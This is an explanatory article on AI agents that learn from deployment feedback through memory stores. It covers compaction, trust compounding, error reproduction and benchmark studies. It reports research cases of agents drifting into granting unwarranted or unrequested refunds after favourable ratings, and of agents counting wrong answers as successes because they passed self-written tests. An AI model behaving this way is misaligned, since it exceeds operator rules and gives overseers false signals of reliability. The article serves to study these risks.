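# AI agents that learn from live deployment feedback: how trust in them compounds, and the risks

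## What it means for a deployed agent to learn from its work

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools that let it do things such as look up an order, edit a file or issue a payment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads the situation, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it finishes the job or gives up. A *deployed agent* is a model doing this in real use, together with its instructions, tools and memory. Its *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does.

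Many deployed agents do not get better at their jobs by doing them, but some now do by carrying lessons from one job to the next, either through notes that later runs can read or through further training on data from live use. An agent that learns this way can stop repeating a mistake, but it can also retain a wrong lesson. As it learns, it also becomes somewhat different from the agent its operator tested.

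### Why an agent repeats yesterday's error

Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds. The weights then stay fixed unless somebody trains the model again. Information about the current job therefore has to reach the model through the *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can take in at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its tool calls. A *session* is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, the agent loses everything not saved outside the model. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), a workshop announcement, says, "Every time you close a session, your agent loses everything it learned."

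*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a debugging assistant that retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The model did not change over the weekend, so the same code is likely to lead it to the same fix. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes the same problem in customer service, where an agent that works out a difficult request today has to work it out again when it recurs tomorrow.

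*Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) counts how often this happens. In 107 sessions of coding agents working on a software toolkit from the company Vercel, Dolezal found 68 facts that agents had rediscovered on different tickets. Agents learned one build requirement in 59 sessions, across 40 tickets. (In one replayed task, the tests failed because a package was present but its compiled output was missing.) Dolezal's employer, Dosu, sells shared memory for agents and has an interest in the number being large, but the pattern is what one would expect from agents with fixed weights and a context window that starts empty.

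A bigger window helps only partly, because models recall less accurately from a window as it fills, an effect known as "context rot". Within a long job, agents usually handle this through *compaction*. When the window is nearly full, the model summarises its contents, and the agent continues in a new window that starts from the summary. According to Anthropic, the summary in Claude Code, its programming agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output, and the agent also gets back the five files it used most recently. Compaction helps an agent finish its current job but does little for the next one, since, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, it works on a single conversation with a single agent.

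Compaction also loses information. Du imagines an agent with 50 interactions a day, whose history is summarized at least three times in a week. On the first day, the agent is told never to call the production database directly. That instruction is important but rare, and rare details tend to vanish by the third summary. The example is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it explains why designers want memory outside the context window.

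### The learning loop

A *memory store* is a set of files or a database, kept outside the model, that an agent writes to in one session and reads from in another. Suppose an online shop runs a support agent and has a rule that customers who return opened goods get store credit, not a refund.

A customer asks to return a pair of headphones. The agent looks up the order, sees that it is two weeks old and refunds the customer's card without asking whether the customer has opened the box. The record of what the agent saw, did and got back is the task's *trajectory*. The next day, a clerk in accounts notices the payment, marks the ticket as wrong and notes that the right answer was store credit. The agent receives the trajectory and the clerk's note, and uses them to write a *lesson*, a short rule or warning for later tasks: when a customer returns an item, ask whether they have opened it, and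 if so offer store credit. The lesson goes into a store of lessons. A week later, another customer wants to return a speaker. The agent searches the stored lessons, finds this one and asks about the box before using the payment tool.

The search at the end is *retrieval*, selecting entries from a store and placing them in the model's input. A lesson can't help the agent if retrieval misses it, so Tablan and colleagues save each lesson with the question that a future agent would probably ask in the middle of a task. Their agent writes lessons only after a task has ended and feedback has arrived. If it tries to write one during a conversation, the system acknowledges the attempt but saves nothing, to keep confident mistakes out of the store.

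Du puts the loop into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ (the customer's message) and has a store $M_t$. The function $R$ retrieves the relevant entries, and the model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$ and current goals $g_t$, picks an action $a_t$. Then $U$ updates the store using the action, what the environment returned ($o_t$) and any reward-like signal ($r_t$), such as the clerk's verdict. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they stay fixed, so all the learning happens in $M$. Since $M$ appears in both lines, its contents influence the agent's actions, which in turn influence what gets stored. This is why Du warns that a single bad entry can pollute a store for many steps afterwards.

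In a good system, $U$ adds new entries and also merges, corrects and prunes stored lessons, usually between sessions. This upkeep is called *consolidation*. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) calls it "dreaming" and justifies it on the grounds that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, describes a test by Anthropic in which Claude noted down the wrong location for a building while playing a video game. The note kept leading it into the same trap until a dreaming pass compared the note with the session log and rewrote it. This correction depended on the log still being available.

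### Verdicts, corrections and hints

The clerk gave the agent both a judgement and the right answer, but agents often get only the judgement. An *outcome verdict* tells the agent only whether a finished task succeeded, while a *correction* supplies the right answer or action after a failure. An agent told only that the headphone ticket went wrong cannot know whether the fault lay in the amount, the method or the decision to refund at all. After a failure with only a verdict, the system built by Tablan and colleagues therefore lets the agent record what to avoid, but not assert a correct action that it cannot verify.

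*Implicit feedback* is a signal inferred from behaviour, such as a customer accepting a proposed solution or a worker editing the agent's draft before sending it. Collecting it takes almost no extra effort, because people produce it in the course of their work, but it is ambiguous. A customer who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up, and a customer who receives money that the shop did not owe will probably be pleased even though the agent made a mistake. In the experiments of Tablan and colleagues, a program compared the final state of a simulated bank's database with the correct one, so the feedback was never wrong. They acknowledge that feedback in deployment can be late, missing or wrong, but they do not study the effects of such noise.

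### Learning in the store and learning in the weights

In the refund example the model never changed, so deleting the lesson brings back the old behaviour. Anthropic uses "agent memory" in this narrow sense, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). The term covers knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. It excludes changes to the weights, what the model learns within a single conversation, and compaction.

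The alternative is to train the model further on its live work, which changes its weights. The agent then has nothing to retrieve, and the change can affect any task, including ones unrelated to refunds. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes a memory product, list the drawbacks: the need for training infrastructure, new evaluation and safety checks for every update, and the risk of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training damages old abilities.

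A memory store is easier to inspect than a model's weights, which have no comparable list of entries to read and delete. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store in which the operator can read and edit every entry, and each change leaves a permanent copy of the earlier version. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* also describes a log of which agent and session a memory came from, and an option to roll back. That log is part of a lesson's *provenance*, the record of which task, source and evidence it came from.

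A readable store can still cause harm. Several agents can share it, so one wrong lesson can reach all of them. New lessons also change what an agent does even when its weights stay the same, so an earlier test result may no longer hold. To record which version of an agent they tested, operators need a *snapshot*, a saved copy of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour at one moment, including its memory.

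### Origins

Agents that learn through stored text or code, with no change to the model's weights, go back to 2023. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a criticism of its own failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. The agent's memory had room for one to three of these notes. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. The system saved a working program to a "skill library" whenever a second instance of GPT-4 judged a task done, and it retrieved the five most relevant programs for each new task. In a fresh world, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in all three runs, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it took 36 rounds and failed in one of three runs. The agent in *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gathers experience on training tasks, extracts written insights and applies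 them to other tasks, rather than retrying the same ones. All three systems learned in games and benchmarks, not from customers.

### How trust compounds

*Compounding trust* is trust in a lesson or an agent that grows with each apparent success and so reduces later checking. This is how trust should work if the successes are real. But an apparent success may not be real, and this problem takes two forms.

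The agent can rely more on a lesson that seems to work. In the memory system of Tablan and colleagues, the agent rates the lessons it retrieves, and the system uses those ratings to estimate how much to trust each lesson. That estimate helps determine how high the lesson ranks in later searches. When a new lesson restates an old one, the system merges it into the old one as supporting evidence. Both are sensible ways to sort a large store, but a lesson near the top comes up more often and so has more chances to earn a good rating. And if the agent follows a lesson and then writes it down again, the system counts the repetition as support, even though the lesson itself caused it.

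A lesson can also seem to work for a reason other than the one stated in it. Shinn and colleagues give an example in which an agent in a simulated house has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug at the first desk, where the lamp also stands, then walks to the second desk and fails to switch on the lamp from there. It writes a note saying that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and recording where the lamp is. On the second try it goes to the first desk, again picks up the mug first, then switches on the lamp and succeeds. The lamp's location helped the agent and the advice about order did not, but the success would count in favour of the whole note.

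The operator can come to check an agent less once it seems to work. In the first week, the shop's manager reads every refund. After two hundred good ones, this seems like a waste of time, so the manager reads only one in twenty. That may well be the right decision, but the agent's corrections also came from those reviews. Suppose the agent learns a wrong lesson and keeps making the same wrong refund. If the manager picks tickets at random and always recognises the error, the first catch comes, on average, at the twentieth wrong refund. The customers who received the earlier ones were pleased and didn't complain, so the agent may have recorded those refunds as successes.

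The two forms meet when an unchecked error enters the store as a success and makes the lesson behind it look more reliable. That lesson shapes new trajectories, and the agent draws the same wrong lesson from them again (*error reproduction*). The manager sees a clean record and so has a reason to check less.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulated case of the first half of this. A customer service agent with a growing memory handled 100 rounds of requests. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and its behaviour shifted abruptly. In another of the paper's examples, a service agent offers refunds to customers who have not asked for one. One simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

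False successes can also occur without a grateful customer. For programming tasks, Shinn and colleagues had the agent write its own tests and stop once its answer passed them. Of the answers that passed, 1.4% were wrong on one benchmark and 16.3% on another. On the second benchmark, the agent solved 77.1% of tasks, slightly fewer than the 80.1% solved by plain GPT-4.

### Four positions

People who build and study these agents draw different conclusions about how they should learn:

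- Agents should write their own lessons and reuse them, because ordinary work already produces enough feedback to learn from.
- Agents should keep records of past work and consult them, but should not distil them into general rules, because the distilling is where errors get in.
- Developers should train the model itself on live use, so that what it learns ends up in the weights.
- Whichever method they choose, operators should test an agent again after it has learned, because their earlier results describe an agent that has since changed.

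An operator could hold the last of these positions along with any of the others. The positions differ on whether an agent learns the right lesson from real outcomes, whether accumulated memory makes it more reliable over time, and whether operators' trust stays in line with the agent's demonstrated performance.

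## The case for letting agents write and reuse their own lessons

Supporters of this position think the checks people already make on an agent's work give it enough to learn from. In the online shop, the clerk in accounts would have looked at the headphone refund even if nobody planned to teach the agent anything. Tablan and colleagues give the example of a document that passes or fails a compliance check. The agent can turn such results into short rules and look them up later without a training run, so the method works even if the operator rents the model from another company and can't retrain it.

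Written lessons also help people control the agent. If the shop's agent starts refunding opened goods, the manager can search its saved lessons for the one that caused the mistake, then correct or delete it. The lessons can outlast the model too, since its replacement can read the same text.

### Verdicts and corrections at a simulated bank

Tablan and colleagues tested the first half of the argument on the banking tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Another model, GPT-5.2, plays the customer and follows a goal the agent can't see. The agent has tools to look up and change records in the bank's database, and it passes a task if the database ends in the correct state. It has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, which makes the tasks hard. The strongest models had published success rates of around 25%, and the best reached only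 about 40% even with the key documents in their instructions.

Each agent went through the full set of 97 tasks four times, starting a new conversation for each attempt. One version had the policy search but no memory. Another wrote lessons from outcome verdicts. A third did the same but also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Both learning versions started with no stored lessons.

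The agent wrote its lessons only after a conversation had ended, as rules with a WHEN part and a THEN part. In the shop, a rule might be "WHEN a customer wants to return an opened item, THEN offer store credit". The WHEN part had to include something the customer visibly said or did, so that a later agent could tell the case from a similar one. The THEN part had to give tool names, products and amounts word for word. When the agent wrote a rule from a correction, a program rejected the rule if it left one of these out. If two rules covered cases that looked alike but needed different actions, the agent joined them into one rule with a branch for each. When the agent was told only that it had failed, it wrote a warning of the form "WHEN this happens, do NOT do that".

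| Model | What the agent learned from | Single-trial success | Tasks solved at least once (of 97) | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Nothing (no memory) | 0.064 | 13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 0.103 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts and corrections | 0.170 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing (no memory) | 0.248 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdicts and corrections | 0.397 | 62 | 0.83 |

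Single-trial success is the share of all conversations that ended well. Mistral Large, a model that organisations can download and run themselves, succeeded in 25 of 388 conversations without memory, 40 with verdicts and 66 with corrections. The gains appeared between rounds, as expected if the memory store caused them. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round, then 18, 16 and 23. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. The agents without memory showed no such rise.

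Corrections clearly helped both models. The evidence that verdicts alone help is weaker, and it matters more to this position because verdicts are the easiest feedback to give and the kind that deployments are most likely to produce. The 95% interval for the gain from verdicts runs from 0.008 to 0.072, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 5 after learning from verdicts and 22 after learning from corrections. To save money, Tablan and colleagues didn't test verdicts alone on Claude Sonnet 5.

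The *hold rate* is the share of successes that the agent repeated on its next attempt at the same task. An agent with no memory has one too. If it solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on every attempt, its hold rate will be about

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

and this is high when the successes cluster on a few easy tasks. Imagine an agent that always solves one task and solves nine others one time in ten. Its success rate is 0.19 and its hold rate is 0.57, although it remembers nothing.

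Mistral Large solved many more tasks with corrections than with no memory, but it was not clearly steadier on the tasks it had solved, with a hold rate of 0.65 with corrections and 0.61 without memory. With verdicts the rate was 0.88, but this is based on only 26 successes, of which the agent repeated 23. A plausible reason for the gap between verdicts and corrections is that an agent learning from verdicts can only save actions it has already managed to carry out, while a correction may describe a sequence the agent can follow only some of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rise in hold rate from 0.70 to 0.83 is probably real, though the interval for the difference only just excludes zero.

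τ-bench has a stricter score, pass^k, which estimates the chance that an agent solves a task in all of $k$ attempts. A task with $c$ successes in four attempts contributes

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{4}{k}$$

to the average. On pass^4, memory made no difference to Mistral Large: in all three conditions it solved 3 of the 97 tasks every time. Tablan and colleagues point out that this follows from the design. The agent usually has to fail a task before it receives the lesson, and a task with one failure and three successes contributes 0.75 to pass^1, 0.5 to pass^2, 0.25 to pass^3 and nothing to pass^4. They are right about the arithmetic. Still, an operator should notice what it implies, which is that somebody's request goes wrong before the agent improves.

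Starting with a finished store avoids this problem. In a second experiment, each model read the store that the other had built from corrections, without adding to it. Mistral Large's score rose from 0.064 to 0.289 with Claude Sonnet 5's store, well above the 0.170 it had reached while building its own, and it now solved 9 tasks in all four attempts. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.248 to 0.314 with the store built by Mistral Large, a much weaker model. So lessons from one agent's mistakes can help another agent avoid them, even when the two run on different models.

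### Has the agent learned, or has it stored the answers?

The agents met each task four times, and after a failure the third version received the complete solution, so the store may simply be an answer key. Tablan and colleagues reply that each conversation is different, because the simulated customer improvises, and that the customer's hidden goal never reaches the store. The agent therefore has to recognise that a rule applies to the current customer. They also cite the transfer results, in which both models improved. Earlier researchers had found that one model's notes can make another model perform worse, because the notes contain habits peculiar to the model that wrote them.

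The reply about varied conversations is good, but the transfer argument is less convincing. Both stores covered the same 97 tasks that the second model was then tested on, and the rules contained the correct tool names and values word for word, so they would help any model that could read them, as an answer key would.

The first round is a better test of whether lessons help with new problems. By the time an agent reached the last tasks in that round, its store held lessons from most of the others. If those lessons had taught it something general about banking, it should have done better on tasks it had never seen. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round, against 6 without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 against 22. These differences are small enough to be chance. Tablan and colleagues suggest that there was little to carry over because each task depends on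 its own rule. Even if they are right, their experiment is evidence only about recurring problems.

Recurring problems are common. Dolezal's coding agents rediscovered the same build requirement in 59 sessions, and an agent that had stored the answer would have been a real improvement.

Rules that apply too widely can also do damage. Mistral Large solved 13 tasks at least once without memory, and of those it solved 11 with verdicts and 10 with corrections, which Tablan and colleagues consider within the range of chance. Their per-task results allow the same check for Claude Sonnet 5, which solved 40 tasks without memory and failed 6 of them on every attempt with memory. It had solved five of those six only once without memory, so luck could easily explain those failures. It had solved the sixth three times out of four, so a bad rule might be the cause there, although one such case among 40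 tasks is weak evidence.

The experiment has three further limits. Each condition ran only once, so the intervals reflect the choice of tasks and not the variation between repeat runs. The feedback was always right, and an agent that receives wrong verdicts or corrections could do much worse. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment, though they have released the data and test code so others can check the results.

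### Applying a correction to a new case

*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) introduces DC-Bench, a benchmark that an agent can't pass just by storing past answers. It has 71 scenarios for agents that work as financial analysts or in customer support. In a typical scenario, the agent does a task about one company and receives a correction, such as to put the USD symbol next to amounts of money. It then gets a task about a different company, to see whether it applies the correction there. The tools are mock-ups with fixed outputs, so every memory system gets the same evidence. GPT-4 grades the result against a checklist, and the average grade is the system's *compliance*.

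The agent scored 10% with no memory, 55% when it could retrieve chunks of the raw record, and 95% with forge_dc, the full system. It scored 12% with Mem0 and 15% with Zep, two memory systems designed mainly to store facts. With two methods that extract procedures from past work, it scored 34% and 49%.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system differs from simple retrieval in what it stores and when the agent sees it. A model groups related corrections and rewrites them as short instructions. It also identifies when in the original job each instruction would have prevented the mistake, and the system delivers the instruction when a later job reaches a similar point. For example, an instruction to search cloud storage folders recursively is essential just before the search but of no use during planning. The system supplies formatting instructions at the start of every job because an ordinary similarity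 search will miss them. A request about a company called Beta, for instance, has nothing in common with the words "include USD".

The system also learns from failures that no person has commented on, such as a tool call that fails and then works on a second try with different settings. On the ten scenarios of this kind, the version without this ability scored 0% and the version with it scored 78%. The ability matters because, in Vahdat and Vaezipoor's view, deployed agents generally get no verdict on whether a job succeeded and have to rely on users' corrections and the agents' own errors during the session. Tablan and colleagues are more optimistic about what ordinary work provides, so the two groups disagree about where lessons will come from, though they agree that written lessons work.

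Short orders also add less to the agent's input. The full system added an average of 159 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 1,705 for chunks of the raw record. Compiling the orders uses about 25,000 tokens once, and the tokens saved exceed that after roughly four jobs.

The results also show that memory can make an agent worse. In one scenario, the agent should leave an old correction alone because it doesn't apply. The agent scored 100% both without memory and with the full system, but 40% with raw chunks and 0% with each of the three intermediate systems. Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that a memory system should add nothing unless something needs to change, and that developers should always compare it with a no-memory baseline.

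They tried adding a one-sentence justification to each order, and compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model they tested. The model sometimes weighed the reason and decided to do something else, so they advise leaving reasons out. But the corrections in DC-Bench are right by design, so compliance measures obedience to good orders. If an order is wrong, an operator would want the agent to stop and weigh it.

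Tablan and colleagues similarly instructed their agent not to soften a rule with conditions it hadn't verified, and not to contradict or weaken any rule whose title began with "VERIFIED RULE". This stops an agent from talking itself out of a correct answer when feedback is perfect, but it would also keep the agent following a clerk's mistake.

DC-Bench has weaknesses as a way to compare systems. Vahdat and Vaezipoor wrote the benchmark, the grading checklists and all five versions of their own system, and adapted the two rival procedure-learning methods. Each version adds several features to the last, so the results don't show how much any one feature contributed. Every scenario starts with an empty store, so the 95% is weak evidence of how an agent would perform after a year of collecting lessons from unrelated jobs. The benchmark does establish that a written correction can change an agent's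 behaviour in a case not mentioned in the correction.

### Choosing what to write down

According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's account of Anthropic's experiments, an agent that saves a rule is predicting that the same pattern will come up again, and an agent that saves a fact is predicting that a later session will use it without checking it again. Tablan and colleagues made these predictions easier by fixing the form of the lesson in advance. Anthropic wanted to know how well Claude models make them on their own.

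In one experiment, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database, a task from the benchmark Continual Learning Bench. After each answer, it was told the correct one and could write a note. Each question started a new session, and Claude kept only its folder of notes from earlier ones. A note was useful only if it helped with later questions, so this experiment comes closer than the banking study to testing whether lessons carry over.

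Successive models used the folder very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of guesses about what had gone wrong, which it never tested. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to turn a wrong answer into a tested rule. Most of its entries gave a rule, the grounds for believing it, the answer to the earlier question and a warning about pitfalls. 박 (2026) reports in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* that memory raised average scores from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5, from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5. Opus 5 therefore gained more from its notes than the newer models did. Better models seem to write better notes and to need them somewhat less.

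Anthropic also tested instructions about what to save. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of having a memory when they were told to record only failures. An agent following that rule has notes on what to avoid but none on what worked. This may partly explain why verdicts helped so little at the simulated bank, where an agent that fails nearly every task has few successes to save. Older models needed more guidance. Sonnet 4.6 opened its notes before answering on less than half of its attempts, and adding one instruction, to read them first and test its guesses, nearly doubled its score. Sonnet 5 read its notes nine times out of ten without being told to.

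In the other experiment, Claude models played the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which players collect badges as they advance. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 memory files in 225 folders and had won one badge. It kept a file for each battle, item and character it encountered. The files went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more effort on them. At one point it began its fourth "main" memory folder and, over 17 steps, created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

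At the same stage, Claude Fable 5 had four badges and kept nine files in two folders, with one overview file above them. It saved plans, routes and rules that it would otherwise have had to work out again, but not its position or money, which the screen shows on every turn. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

Fable 5 is far more capable than Sonnet 3.7 and would presumably play better with any notes, or with none, so its notes shouldn't get credit for all of the extra badges. But the two models made very different choices about what to save when they had the same freedom. Together with the database results, this supports Anthropic's conclusion that stronger models are better judges of what to save. Anthropic now gives its leading models only brief guidance, which is to write a note when somebody asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping.

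Better judgement doesn't guarantee true lessons. Fable 5, the model with the tidy folder, threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures in *Pokémon* to catch, and missed every time. It then changed the rhythm of its button presses, caught the Magikarp at once, and wrote a note recommending a change of rhythm after three or more failures. Fable 5 treated one success as evidence for the method, but catches depend partly on chance, so the next ball might have worked anyway.

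### Correcting notes between sessions

A growing store of lessons needs revision, but careless revision can destroy it. If a model rewrites the whole text after every job, details disappear, as in Du's example of a history that the model summarises three times in a week. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by keeping lessons as separate items in a list called a playbook. After a task, the model draws lessons from the trajectory and proposes small edits, such as adding or changing an item. Ordinary program code merges these edits into the list and leaves all other items unchanged. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. Vahdat and Vaezipoor place ACE among the methods that need an outside measure of success, which may be missing in deployment.

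In May, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced Anthropic's "dreaming", a larger revision in which a scheduled process reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and tidies the store. It resembles "sleep-time compute", an idea from researchers at the company Letta and at UC Berkeley, in which a model uses idle time to reorganise what it knows. The main advantage is that reviewing many sessions can show what turned out to matter.

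The wrong location note that dreaming corrected came from the *Pokémon Red* experiment. Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude used the nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark, but at some point it wrote down that the building was on the eastern side. So when Claude left the building, it recorded that it had finished Mt. Moon. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. This should have exposed the error, but its navigation tool didn't show the drop, and Claude decided it had fallen because it had walked too far west.

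According to 机器之心, Anthropic then ran the game from that point with each version of the note. With the uncorrected note, Claude went back to the earlier road three times and wrote that it should stop going in circles. After an automatic reply to continue, it retreated to the previous town, and the run ended before it reached Cerulean City, the next destination. With the note that dreaming had corrected, Claude walked straight back to Mt. Moon and reached Cerulean City.

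This is only one pair of runs, and Anthropic chose which error to correct. The case is still useful because bad outcomes alone did not correct Claude's belief. Claude had direct evidence that its note was wrong, but it used the note to explain that evidence away.

Anthropic also used dreaming to build reference works. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents read about 350,000 internal files from a software company Anthropic had bought and wrote a wiki about them. On 25 test questions, agents with only a search tool met 53% of the grading criteria, while agents that also had the wiki met 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. On a set of merger documents, where most questions required facts from several files, the wiki raised the score from 73% to 87%. It gave no clear benefit on another legal task, where a search could usually find the answer in one file. In one case the agents produced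 a wiki 1.77 times as long as the documents it was supposed to condense.

In a different wiki, several agents summarising contracts into one shared table overwrote each other's entries and left out terms, a problem that is relevant to written lessons in general. A legal brief based on the result covered 41 of the 57 facts that the graders were looking for. Claude reviewed the failure and changed the instructions so that one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted its terms exactly, after which coverage rose. Tablan and colleagues built the same precaution, exact wording for the decisive details, into their system from the start.

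### Reading and deleting in practice

Operators have good tools for keeping control of a written store. Anthropic's *Memory tool* leaves the files on the operator's own systems. In Anthropic's managed service, a company can make a shared store read-only for its agents and give each user a separate store that the agents can change. This limits how far one bad lesson can spread. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, Dreaming takes a store and up to 100 past sessions and writes its result to a new store, leaving the original unchanged. The shop's manager could compare the two before letting the agent use the new one.

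These tools help only if people use them, and the experiments offer little evidence about whether they will. Tablan and colleagues ran Spark without human curation. Programs filtered new lessons, merged duplicates, reconciled conflicts and derived further rules that no agent had written. In the Mt. Moon case, a model found the error. Both designs are reasonable for a large store, since having a person read every entry would cancel out the effort saved. But the argument for control depends on people reading the entries, and these experiments test whether an agent's memory can improve without human readers.

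Lessons that an agent loads in every session also need more checking than those in files it rarely opens, where an error may never matter. Claude Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines (or the first 25 kilobytes) of its main memory file into every session, so an error there reaches every job. A manager with half an hour a week for checking would do best to spend it on those lines.

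## The case for keeping records of past work but not the rules drawn from them

After the headphone refund, the shop's agent could have saved the ticket with the clerk's note, the rule about opened boxes that it drew from them, or both. People who hold this position would keep only the ticket and note. When somebody returns a speaker, the agent finds the headphone ticket and works out again what follows from it.

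Those who favor keeping only records prefer an account of what happened to a rule, which is a guess about why it happened and can easily be wrong when the agent knows only that it failed. They can accept the gains that Tablan and colleagues measured from stored lessons and still think that records would work as well, with fewer errors. Records alone can help. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) had agents save their successful trajectories and read them as examples before later tasks. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, success rose from 73% to 89%.

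### Agents copy what they retrieve

A store of records has its own problem because agents imitate the cases in it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four past cases, each with an input and the agent's output. When the new input closely resembled an old one, the new output usually resembled the old output too. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*, and they also saw it when the driving agent ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

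If the old output was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake, and saving the new case stores the mistake a second time. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for deciding what to save, testing each agent on between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
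| Nothing beyond a starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every case | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Cases that a model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Cases that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new, though only barely for the network agent. The last policy, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, worked best for all three agents. Using a model's judgement instead left the driving agent below its starting level.

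To check whether old mistakes were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's own paths with correct ones. The agent did better immediately. Under the two looser policies, its lead over the original version kept growing, as one would expect if errors were building up in the store.

Deleting bad cases helped only when the agent's work was graded reliably. The system deleted a case if the agent had retrieved it several times and had generally done badly with it. When the work was graded against known answers, this raised the hospital agent's score to 42.7% and the network agent's to 67.7%. When a model did the grading, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model's grades sometimes led the system to delete good cases.

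These results show that an agent can get worse if its operator keeps every record without checking outcomes. They don't show that records are better than rules, because all the stores held past cases and no written rules. The case against rules also needs an argument that writing them adds errors that are harder to remove.

### How a wrong rule comes back

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue for keeping records of past work but not the rules drawn from them. Suppose the shop's agent correctly refunds a customer's card for an unopened kettle, then writes the rule "refund the card for any return within 30 days", leaving out the condition that the item must be unopened. A week later, a customer returns an opened speaker. The agent retrieves the rule and refunds the card, the customer is pleased, and the ticket enters the agent's memory as a success.

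At the end of the month, the agent reads through its successful tickets to write new lessons. The speaker ticket is among them, and the agent infers from it that returns within 30 days get a card refund. The old rule doesn't have to be in front of the agent when this happens, because its effect is already in the ticket. This is error reproduction, a term from Wang and colleagues, who write it as

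$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e_j \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

where $s_{\text{parent}}$ is the old rule, $e_j$ the trajectory it shaped, $H$ the set of records the agent later reads, and $s_{\text{candidate}}$ the new rule.

Now suppose the manager finds the first rule and deletes it. The speaker ticket is still in the store, and so is the second rule. If the manager deletes that one as well, the agent can draw a third from the same ticket. Wang and colleagues split the chance that one round of lesson-writing puts such a rule back into three factors:

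$$\Pr(\text{a bad rule returns}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the agent reads records made under a bad rule, $\alpha$ is the chance that it then writes a bad rule, and $\eta$ is the chance that the store accepts it. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, a bad rule would return in one round out of ten. Deleting the first rule keeps it from shaping new tickets, but $q$ stays above zero while the agent can retrieve the old tickets. A bad rule need not return, because a good filter lowers $\eta$ and excluding every affected record brings $q$ to zero.

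It is much less clear how often harmful rules lead to more harmful rules. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. This is only a correlation, and hard tasks could make a rule and its descendants both look harmful without either doing any harm. The group sizes are also missing, so even the largest gap is hard to interpret.

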